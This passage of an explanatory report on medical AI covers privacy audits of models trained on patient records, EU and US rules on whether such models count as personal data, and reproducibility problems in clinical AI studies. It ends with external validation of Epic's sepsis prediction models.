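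To test whether a model was recalling one patient or using general patterns, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change made the diagnosis disappear, they concluded that the model was recalling that patient. In the two cases they illustrate, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions held for similar ages, which suggests general patterns. This method is less reliable than a comparison with held-out patients because many diseases depend on age.

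They also tried to work out which of 10,000 patients had been in the training data. The model's output differed slightly between patients who were in the data and those who were not, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 1,024 codes from each patient's history. Identifying patients this way would matter little for MIMIC, since it would reveal only that someone had been a patient at Beth Israel, but it would reveal the diagnosis if the model had been trained on records from an HIV clinic.

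Patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data are easier to single out, so the researchers tested them separately. Two prompts raised concern, but the rare codes in them were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, and anyone who already knew those diagnoses would have learned little from the model.

Both models were trained on coded records from hundreds of thousands of patients, and neither audit found a reliable way to extract an individual patient's private information. Neither audit tested every attack, and an attacker who could read a model's parameters might extract more than one limited to prompts.

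### Models trained on clinical notes

Clinical notes contain names, unusual phrases and family details that coded records lack. Researchers worried that models could reveal such details even before generative models were common. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' details from a version of BERT, an early language model, that had been trained on clinical notes. According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, simple methods failed, but Lehman's team warned that more advanced ones might work. BERT was also a difficult target because it is designed to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. The usual test gives a model the start of a document and compares its continuation with the original, so it does not work well on BERT.

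The test suits newer models much better. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026) applied it to several of them. One was Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained partly on MIMIC notes. It was given the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of MIMIC-III notes. In 15.3% of cases, its continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row, or roughly 20 words. The figure was 0.1% for Llama 2, the general model on which Me-LLaMA was built.

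Many of these matches may be harmless. When the researchers read 400 long matches that another medical model had produced from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer. Hospital notes also contain a lot of standard wording, so the 15.3% probably includes many phrases that appear in thousands of patients' notes.

A second experiment looked for patients' details directly. The researchers trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to diagnose patients from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale. They deliberately left names and dates in the records to see what the model would retain. Training raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. Given the start of each training record, the model then reproduced 3,192 identifiers:

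- 2,212 dates and ages;
- 901 names;
- 79 locations.

Staff checked each identifier the model produced against the patient's notes, but not all of them are evidence of memorisation. In the researchers' invented example, the leaked name belongs to a doctor who signed a scan report, and a model could learn to guess the name of a doctor who signs hundreds of reports. A count for patients held out of training would have shown how many identifiers the model could guess. Even so, no hospital should release a model trained on notes with the names left in.

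De-identification would help but would leave some sensitive details. In a sample of 200 outputs that overlapped with the originals, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships, most of which a de-identification tool would not target.

Stopping training early does not solve the problem either. Developers usually stop when a model no longer improves on held-out patients, since further training tends to make it fit the training data too closely. In the Yale experiment, the model kept improving until the seventh pass through the data, but memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth.

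The note models were also much larger. Me-LLaMA has about 260 times as many parameters as Stibbe and colleagues' model, and Li and colleagues found that larger models memorised more. Repetition in the notes is another likely cause. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) showed in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that language models piece together memorised text from similar but not identical passages, and that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a few words, so the training data may contain dozens of near-copies of notes for a patient with a long stay. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave these in.

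Image generators can also memorise their training data. According to *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), diffusion models, which make the best synthetic scans, were more prone to this than two older types of generator. More training data and smaller models reduced memorisation, and training for too long increased it.

### PhysioNet's rule for derived models

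PhysioNet's rule for datasets made from MIMIC also applies to trained models, so researchers should share these models only on the same terms as the source data. The evidence on notes supports this caution. Without such terms, anyone could download a model like Me-LLaMA and prompt it for passages from Boston discharge summaries without applying for a credential.

The rule is too broad for simpler models. It makes no exception for size, so it covers a score with 40 coefficients, which researchers would normally print in a journal article. The rule also comes from guidelines, not the data use agreement, whose ten clauses do not mention models. Whether posting a model elsewhere breaks the agreement therefore depends on whether the model gives others access to the data, which an audit could help settle.

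### When a model counts as personal data

In Europe, a model that contains personal data falls under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, set out its view in December 2024 after a request from the Irish authority. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance of:

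- extracting that person's data from the model itself;
- getting that person's data from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority may therefore demand more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a hospital's own staff can use. A filter that blocks names in the answers helps with the second condition but not the first, because someone with a copy of the model can remove the filter. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks included in that test.

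Developers also have to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that a developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer breached the GDPR's accountability duty.

Whether a model is anonymous also matters if it was trained unlawfully. Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records without a legal basis and sells it to a clinic. If the model still contains personal data, the clinic has to check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A company with a weak legal case therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, and authorities have a good reason to ask for proof.

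The board has since drafted more general guidance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or draw an inference that depends on it. The last criterion distinguishes memorisation from prediction, as the audits do. In one example, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay, and predicts that a new applicant won't either. The applicant was never in the records, so the prediction doesn't make them personal data. To decide whether an inference depends on someone's record, the guidelines suggest producing the data with and without that record and comparing the results.

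Under the guidelines, an AI model is not anonymous if a prompt containing some facts about a patient makes it reveal something new from that patient's record. A contractual ban on such prompts does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. By that standard, PhysioNet's agreement alone would not make a model anonymous.

The guidelines also warn that anonymous data can become personal again as re-identification methods improve. This is a particular problem for a model that people have already downloaded.

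US law is simpler but offers less protection. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified records, and presumably does not cover a model trained on them. A model that can reproduce names from identifiable records, like the one in the Yale experiment, would probably count as protected health information.

### Choosing how to release a model

A developer can publish the model's weights (its parameters), share them only with approved users, let outsiders query the model on the developer's own server, or release nothing.

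| Option | What an outsider can check | What the developer can do if a leak comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone can download the model | Accuracy on their own patients, and resistance to any attack | Publish a warning and a corrected version, but not recall copies |
| Credentialed weights: approved users download it under an agreement | The same, plus a full audit if they also have the training data | Stop new downloads and ask known users to delete their copies |
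| Hosted use only: users send queries to the developer's server | Accuracy, if they may send patients' records to the server, and resistance to attacks through prompts | Add a filter, check the logs, or shut the model down |
| No release | Only what the developer publishes or lets them test on site | Delete the model |

Open weights let the most people test a model, but testers without the training data often can't tell whether a suspicious output is a real patient's private information or a wrong guess. Someone with a MIMIC credential can check the records. Credentialed weights therefore allow a better audit than open weights, at least when the same people can get the data. The developer also has to share a list of the patients in the training set, because auditors can't otherwise distinguish them from the held-out patients. For MIMIC, this takes only a file of the random patient numbers,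 shared under the same agreement.

MIMIC's users may also not need the weights. The data use agreement requires them to share the code behind published results, and Stibbe and colleagues limited training to four days. A credentialed team with the code and similar computers could train a similar, though not identical, model. Retraining a model with billions of parameters would take far more computing, so the weights of such models matter more.

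Hosted use gives the developer the most control while still letting outsiders try the model. But a hospital has to send its own patients' records to someone else's server, which raises the same problems as sending them to a commercial chatbot. The developer can also change the model between two tests without telling anyone.

Keeping the model on a secure platform protects patients best but allows the least independent checking. Outsiders cannot test the claims made for Foresight, for example, or the fears about it. The model's holder could let an independent team audit it on the platform and publish the results, which would reveal very little about any patient.

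Releasing the weights only to credentialed users seems a reasonable default for a model trained on coded records from a few hundred thousand patients, and the audits suggest that the remaining risk is small. A model trained on notes needs more care, even if the notes were de-identified, because the developer cannot be sure that the software removed every identifier. At a minimum, the developer should run an audit that includes held-out patients and a deliberately overfitted model, and publish the results with the weights.

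A hospital that adapts a model like Me-LLaMA to its own notes and posts the result online may release text from the records of the Boston patients in the original training data, as well as from its own patients' records. Li and colleagues found that after further training on medical exam questions, a model still shared 50% to 87% of its memorised passages with the earlier version.

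## Reproducing a published result

An outside team can test a released model on new patients, but to check the accuracy its developers reported, the team has to repeat their work on the same patients.

Suppose the Toronto team wants to confirm the published accuracy of the sepsis model trained on 40,000 intensive care records. It needs:

- the data, in the version the first team used;
- the cohort definition, which is the set of rules for including patients;
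- the preprocessing code, which turns raw records into the model's inputs and, for example, fills in missing blood tests;
- the training code and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model);
- the random seeds, numbers that fix chance choices such as which patients go into the test set.

Losing the random seed does the least harm, since a sound result should barely change with a different seed. Without the cohort definition, a team trying to reproduce the result may study different patients.

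Access rules decide only whether the team can get the data. Everything else depends mainly on what the first team publishes.

| Access | Data | Code, cohort definition and seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can download them at once | The first team can keep them back unless its journal objects |
| Credentialed | Anyone who qualifies can download them | PhysioNet's agreement requires users to share the code behind published results, but nobody checks that it runs |
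| Restricted | The data holder decides, and may allow analysis only on its own platform | The holder's contract may cover them. UK Biobank makes teams return their results |
| Private | Nobody outside the first team and its partners can get them | The first team can still publish them |

Code normally contains no patient records, so Wu and colleagues see little privacy reason to withhold it. But researchers have uploaded UK Biobank records to GitHub with their code, which is a good reason to check the folder for data before publishing it.

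### How many papers an outsider could rerun

Wu and colleagues surveyed 528 papers from three conferences on AI in health and 2,082 from PubMed, the main index of medical research, all from 2018 to 2024. They used software to search each paper for links to code sites and the names of well-known public datasets. By this measure, 74% of the papers used private data or shared no code. About 60 to 70% of the conference papers mentioned a public dataset, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Four-fifths of the sample came from PubMed, so the 74% figure mostly describes medical journals.

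A keyword search makes mistakes in both directions. A paper may name MIMIC only to compare its own data with it, or may use a public dataset that is not on the list. Wu and colleagues therefore read 30 of the papers themselves. The search had marked ten as using public data. Nine of those did, but so did six others it had missed, so the true share was 50%, compared with the search's estimate of 33%. The sample is small, but most of the errors were missed uses of public data, so the survey overstates how much the field relies on private data.

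The 74% figure would change less than this suggests, because it also counts papers without code. Only seven of the 30 papers shared code, so the other 23, or 77%, would have counted as private or without code whatever data they used. Missing code therefore seems to be the larger obstacle, and authors could share their code without a hospital's permission.

Reviews of particular fields have found similar gaps. According to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, 34 of 86 studies of AI in intensive care provided public code. *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that read images from inside the coronary arteries. Of the 39 papers that passed its quality check, 35 used only private data. The reviewers found one public dataset, but it was unavailable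 when they looked for it.

Wu and colleagues also found that papers with public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. This is only a correlation. Well-known groups may be more likely to share their code, and a paper on MIMIC has a ready audience of other MIMIC users. The two groups' citation counts overlap so much that a single researcher might not notice any benefit from sharing, as Wu and colleagues accept.

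### Rebuilding the MIMIC mortality studies

A second team with the same data may still fail to select the same patients. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the cohorts of 28 published studies that had used MIMIC to predict deaths, following each paper's description. In half of the 38 experiments they compared, their sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one.

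| Patients the paper described | Sample reported | Sample rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| First intensive care stays with basic measurements | 10,066 | 10,696 |
| Patients with a code for acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 |
| Adults in medical intensive care for 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 | 18,396 |
| Adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 | 21,969 |

The first cohort was one of the closest matches, and its author had described it at length in a PhD thesis. The last cohort differed the most, by 11,767 patients.

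Many papers left out ordinary details, such as the minimum length of stay or whether a patient's second admission counted, some of which probably seemed too obvious to mention. Several studies of deaths in the year after discharge reported death rates at least ten percentage points below those in the rebuilt cohorts, most likely because they excluded patients who died in hospital and did not report this. Vague wording also caused problems. "Medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of the medical team, and some patients belong to only one of these groups.

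Public code would have settled most of these questions, but only three of the 28 papers had it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older studies because they used MIMIC-II, which covers fewer years than MIMIC-III, and because Johnson and colleagues did not ask any of the authors for help. However, they dropped two studies whose criteria were too complex to follow, so the full record was a little worse than the results for these 28.

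They then trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort. Logistic regression, a simple method that predates modern machine learning, matched or beat the best published model in 64% of the comparisons. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did so in 82%. These results don't prove that the published models were poor, since the cohorts differed and some studies had predicted deaths only as a quick test of a method built for something else. But they do mean a reader could not tell whether a new model was better than the last one or had been tested on patients whose deaths were easier to predict.

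### Newer replications

Vague definitions can still make a result hard to reproduce. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (2022) describes an attempt to repeat a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The second team matched the original cohort closely, but the original outcome rate in the comparison group was three times theirs. According to the original paper, an event counted only if it was the main diagnosis at discharge, but the method it cited counted the diagnosis in any position. The second team tried both rules. The published hazard ratio, which compares the risk in two groups, was 0.6 times their result under one rule and 1.4 times under the other, so the original team may have used neither.

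Partial code leaves similar doubts. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a 2026 paper on MIMIC-IV, compares eight algorithms across 27 groups of patients. Readers can get the data, but the available scripts include the cohort rules for only one group and omit the code for five of the algorithms. The paper reports this limitation more candidly than most papers do.

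AI agents have greatly reduced the work of replication. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, gave an agent 20 published papers based on SEER, the American cancer registry that NIH closed to Chinese institutions in 2025. The agent read each paper and wrote its own analysis code. Liu and colleagues split the papers into 2,190 claims and counted a number as reproduced if the agent came within 5% of it. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, ranging from 99.5% for a paper on bone cancer to 53.3% for one on cervical cancer.

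The agent failed on 420 claims. For 212 of them, the data were no longer available. Another 47 failed because the paper did not describe the analysis fully, and 48 failed because of the agent's own mistakes. The SEER registry dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, so researchers can no longer rebuild some older cohorts exactly. Liu and colleagues chose papers for which a supplement with the Detroit data still exists, so the success rate for SEER papers in general is probably lower.

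They also had agents change one reasonable choice at a time, such as the cohort definition, to see whether the conclusions held. The agents flagged major effects in 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and rejected nine, so the published conclusions were more robust than the number of flags suggested.

*RECLAIM* (2026) measured how much shared materials help an agent reproduce machine learning papers in general. The best agent it tested reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 27% without the weights and 12% without the code. Stronger agents would raise all three figures, but the gaps would probably remain, because an agent has to guess whatever a paper leaves out.

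Automation makes replication easier mainly for credentialed data. An AI agent could now rerun every MIMIC-IV paper that shares its code, provided its language model meets PhysioNet's conditions on storing data. Nobody can do this for the coronary imaging papers. Replication also requires data holders to keep old versions available, which conflicts with removing patients who withdraw. A few hundred withdrawals would hardly change a result from a collection of 500,000 people, but they might change one from a rare-disease registry of 1,000 patients.

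### Common formats and shared code

Cohorts would be easier to rebuild if researchers started from the same tables. Wang, McDermott and colleagues released *MIMIC-Extract*, a program that turns MIMIC-III's raw records into a standard set of inputs for prediction models. OMOP, which the Amsterdam database uses, lets the same cohort definition run on several hospitals' databases. MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, is a newer format designed for machine learning.

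Few teams use these tools consistently. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* reports that only a limited number of MIMIC studies follow uniform preprocessing, data splits and measures of accuracy. One reason may be that standard inputs don't suit every question. For example, a team studying sedation may need a variable that the shared program leaves out.

Shared code can also spread mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that many researchers reuse preprocessing scripts that nobody has properly audited. If such a script wrongly drops patients who died in their first hours, every team using it will get matching but wrong results. Shared code still seems the better choice, since one person who finds the error can correct it for everybody.

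### Results that reproduce and still mislead

A second team can reproduce a result exactly and still find that it is invalid. In 2022 a paper reported perfect predictions of which lung cancer patients in MIMIC-III would have a long stay in intensive care. Ramachandra, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022) reran the work in *Perfectly predicting ICU length of stay*. Because one group of patients was much smaller than the other, the original team had created artificial patients by blending similar real ones. It did this before setting aside the test patients, so some of the blends used to train the model contained data from patients it was later tested on. When Ramachandra and colleagues corrected this and other errors, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to about 0.89. They could show this because they could download the same patient data, and they published their own code.

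Another common error in MIMIC research is to predict death during a hospital stay from diagnosis codes, which coders assign after the patient leaves. The model is then using information from the future. A code for cardiac arrest, for instance, reveals a good deal about how the stay ended. The December 2025 study *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* found that this inflates accuracy and may leave a model useless at the bedside. The study suggests that the problem is probably at least as common in private datasets, but it could not test this.

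A correct MIMIC result describes only one hospital in Boston, but researchers can test it on a second credentialed database. *Pre-extubation calculated serum osmolality and early invasive reintubation in critically ill adults* (2026), a study of patients who need a breathing tube again soon after its removal, finalized its analysis on MIMIC-IV and then applied it unchanged to eICU's hospitals. This is a much stronger check than rerunning the analysis on MIMIC-IV, though both databases are American and eICU's records date from 2014 and 2015.

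Results can differ a lot between places. *Replicating a COVID-19 study in a national England database* (2025) repeated a regional study of Covid patients with national records. Every factor that was significant in the region was also significant nationally, but in the analysis of people with type 2 diabetes and their controls, body weight mattered much less and having diabetes or chronic lung disease mattered much more. The two databases used different coding systems, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was real.

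#### Reusing the same test patients

Wu and colleagues found that over 28% of recent papers at one specialist conference used MIMIC. When many teams test on the same patients and only the best results get published, some of the apparent progress is due to luck.

Suppose 100 teams build models that are each right for 85% of patients, and all test them on the same 1,000 people. The standard error of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 88%, although it was no better than the rest. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult patients, which narrows the spread, but beating the previous best score by one point on a much-used test set is still weak evidence of a better model.

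Testing on a newer MIMIC release helps less than it seems to. MIMIC-III covers the same Boston hospital until 2012, and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so many patients are in both under different random ID numbers. The training data for a model built on MIMIC-III therefore includes some of the patients in MIMIC-IV. A developer can mostly avoid this overlap by testing on MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards.

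#### Test data that a language model has already read

If a language model's training data included the test cases, a high score could reflect recall. Me-LLaMA was trained on MIMIC notes, so testing it on those notes would inflate its score. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a commercial model was trained on. Its developers should not have MIMIC's notes, but researchers have published examples, and some files derived from MIMIC are openly available.

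The Chengdu liver records that Qiu and colleagues used have stayed with the hospital, so a language model is very unlikely to have trained on them. Fewer people can rerun a test on restricted records, but a high score on them is harder to attribute to memorization.

#### Public images with unreliable labels

Some image collections that are easy to download have unreliable labels. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images that became a standard benchmark after its release in 2017. Software assigned its disease labels by searching radiologists' reports for keywords, and later work found errors in the labels. Two teams can therefore get matching scores that both measure how well a model imitates the software. CheXpert, a later collection from Stanford, labels uncertain findings as uncertain and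 includes a test set of 500 studies that radiologists labelled by hand.

Merging collections adds another risk. A popular set from Guangzhou contains 5,863 chest X-rays of children, labelled as pneumonia or normal. During the pandemic, some developers used children's images like these as the comparison group for adults with Covid. A model could then score very well by telling children from adults. Anyone who reran the code on the same files would get the same score, and would find the flaw only by checking where the images came from.

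### The dispute over Google's mammography model

In January 2020 a Google Health team reported in *Nature* that its AI system could outperform radiologists at finding breast cancer in screening mammograms. On American data, its rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the original readings, and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. On British data, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The team had used two large sets of images under licence and did not release its code, saying that the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware".

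Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in the same journal that October, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The Google team had said its written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software. The critics pointed out that the paper did not give the learning rate or the number of passes through the data for two of the three neural networks combined in the system. It also left out the settings for the random changes made to images during training, which can affect accuracy considerably.

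They accepted that the team might be unable to share the mammograms. In that case, they argued, it could release the model's predictions with the correct answers, so that others could at least redo the statistics. It could also publish the code with a few artificial images to show how it worked, and let a few independent experts see the data and verify the analysis. Without such steps, they wrote, the paper amounted to the "promotion of a closed technology".

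The Google team answered in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that transparency matters but said that releasing data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, which is why hospitals rarely publish large sets of mammograms with cancer outcomes. They were also reluctant to release the model, because nobody had settled who would be liable if an unrestricted medical AI harmed someone, and because a model's parameters might expose information about the patients in its training data. The team also published an addendum with more detail on its methods.

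The reply is convincing about the images, which belonged to other institutions and came with licences. The privacy concern about the parameters was reasonable in 2020, and later evidence that models trained on clinical notes and scans can memorise them has strengthened it. But neither point explains why the original paper left out a learning rate, which reveals nothing about any patient. The reply also gives no good reason to refuse the most modest request, which was to let a few outside experts check the analysis under supervision. The critics' case was limited too, because rerunning Google's code on Google's images would have checked the calculations but not how the system performs elsewhere.

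### Data released only for checking

A data holder can grant the critics' request without giving up control. The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) is an online platform where doctors submit cases and other doctors try to diagnose them. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 of these cases and 40,762 physician diagnoses. They found that combining doctors' answers with those of language models gave more accurate diagnoses than either group alone.

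Human Dx promises to share the full dataset with any researcher at an accredited academic institution who wants to verify the paper's results and agrees not to use it for anything else. The terms forbid commercial use, training a model on the cases, and entering them into commercial language models that learn from what users type. Human Dx says it set these limits because the cases describe patients like those seen in practice and the dataset records how well individual doctors performed. It also wants to keep the cases off the internet so that they remain useful for testing future models.

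Access granted only for reproducing a published result is far narrower than access under MIMIC's terms, which let a credentialed user pursue almost any research question. This restriction suits test data particularly well, because a benchmark loses its value once models have trained on it. As with MIMIC, the data holder in principle cannot refuse a critic who qualifies.

The arrangement gives no right to the data to journalists, patients' groups or regulators, because they do not work at accredited academic institutions. A checker who finds an error can report it, but may not be free to use the same cases to show that another method works better, which is often how scientists correct earlier work. Because Human Dx sends researchers the data, it also relies on them to keep their word. Running the check on a secure platform would protect the cases better. Zöller and colleagues do not say how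 many people have asked for the data or how long they waited, and those figures would show whether the promise works.

### Whether to publish studies that nobody can rerun

Journals could refuse papers based on private data. The main argument for this is that errors in medical AI are common and authors often miss them. Outsiders caught the flawed lung cancer result because they had the data. In the coronary imaging review, only 16 of the 39 papers divided their data by patient. In most of the others, images or lesions from the same person could have ended up in both the training and the test set, which makes a model look better than it is. Without the data, readers can spot such a mistake only if the paper describes it.

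A strict rule can also change behaviour. Haibe-Kains and colleagues note that genomics researchers generally release code and data with a paper because journals enforce it. Wu and colleagues found that conferences that require code get much more of it. In *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, every paper accepted by the time the collection's introduction was written linked to its code and explained how to get the data. *PLOS ONE* had received more than 100 submissions despite asking for this openness.

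The argument against refusing papers that use restricted data is that much of what medicine needs to know is in records that hospitals cannot release. Patients in Bern may have consented to research but not to publication of their scans, and if they have a rare heart defect, researchers have few other patients to study. If journals took only public data, even more research would rely on intensive care records from Boston, and hospitals in countries with strict privacy laws would have less reason to publish. A hospital that tests a commercial product on its own patients and finds that it fails should be able to publish that result, even if nobody else can see the records.

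Another problem with refusal is that public data do not guarantee that a result can be checked. Most of the MIMIC mortality studies were nearly as hard to repeat as private ones because they were published without code. A private study with complete code can be more useful than a public one without it, since another hospital can run the same analysis on its own patients.

Journals should probably publish studies that use private data on stricter terms. Researchers can almost always share their code, cohort definition and hyperparameters. Releasing each patient's prediction and the correct answer, without other details, would let readers recalculate the accuracy, though hospitals with very few patients would need to check that this identifies nobody. For a claim that could change care, such as that a system beats radiologists, the journal could also require an independent reviewer to rerun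 the analysis at the hospital before publication. That would take some hospital staff time and perhaps a week of the reviewer's time, which is little compared with the cost of a clinical trial based on a mistake.

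## Testing a medical AI system whose training data are closed

A hospital can test a commercial sepsis alarm without the developer's patient records by running the alarm on its own patients and counting how often it is right. This is possible even for a product like Google's mammography system, whose original study nobody outside Google can rerun.

But the hospital cannot work out from its result why the system makes mistakes, or whether the developer's own figures were sound. Closed data can hide several faults:

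- The same patients may be in both the training data and the test data, which makes the developer's accuracy figure too high.
- Some labels may be wrong. If a developer took its sepsis cases from billing codes, the system learned to predict billing.
- Some groups may be missing. A system trained on few patients over 85 may do badly on them, and an average over all patients will not reveal it.

Evaluators have four ways to test a system without getting the data themselves, and some uncover more of these faults than others.

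### A hospital runs the product on its own patients

Epic Systems makes the patient record software used in a large share of American hospitals, as well as prediction models that run inside it. One of these models, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three hospital sites whose records outsiders cannot see.

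University of Michigan researchers checked that figure in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They took the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and worked out for themselves which patients had developed sepsis. According to Malcom's article for the university, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also left out scores given after a clinician had stepped in, when a warning is of little use. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

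Sepsis occurred in roughly 66 of every 1,000 stays. With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, it went off in about 180 of those 1,000 stays, and about 22 of those 180 patients had sepsis. Doctors would therefore have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, and the alarm would have missed about 44 cases.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to look at many patients. Ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. Epic added that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

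The point about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, as saying that Michigan's hospital used 6 for inpatients and that many others used 5 or 6. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the system would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so no setting would have improved it. The 183 patients count in Epic's favour, but they were only about 7% of the sepsis cases. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. If the alarm caused that reduction, it would matter more than any accuracy figure, but an association does not show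 that it did.

Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, which the doctors already know. When a later Michigan study tested the model only on data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. A hospital's own test can expose a labelling problem, but the researchers could explain the poor score only because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis.

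A model's test results at one hospital may not hold at another. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

### A silent test of the newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records before using it. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for this. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a group that includes nine acute care hospitals, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it:

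1. Staff matched Epic's inputs to the fields in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.
2. From March to August 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The system stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians.
3. The researchers identified the sepsis cases by computer and read 35 records to check that the computer had applied the definitions correctly.
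4. They compared the scores with the cases, for all patients and then by sex, race, ethnicity, urgency on arrival, type of encounter and type of hospital.

Hiding the scores from doctors matters because an alarm changes what they do. A doctor who gets one may order a blood culture and antibiotics. Some definitions of sepsis include those orders, so an alarm can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis.

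Dutta and colleagues tested one model against three definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 encounters. Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. SEP-1, which American hospitals use to report the quality of their care, gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. The CDC's definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions can therefore both report correct AUROCs for the same model that differ by 0.09.

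The new version seems much better than the old one. At one threshold it caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to examine about nine patients per case found. At Michigan, the old version required a similar number of examinations per case but caught only a third of the cases. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different patients and definitions. Part of the improvement may still come from data that reflect doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. When the researchers kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order early when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

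Other hospitals have tested more of Epic's models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 outside studies and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| Epic model, and what it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration: intensive care transfer or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
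| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care: death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was higher in every comparison, though only slightly for deterioration. The gap for the end-of-life model is partly due to which patients were tested. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, among whom it is harder to tell who will die soon. The third, of more than 200,000 older adults, found 0.82. Patel and colleagues also warn that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, in which case the true averages are even lower.

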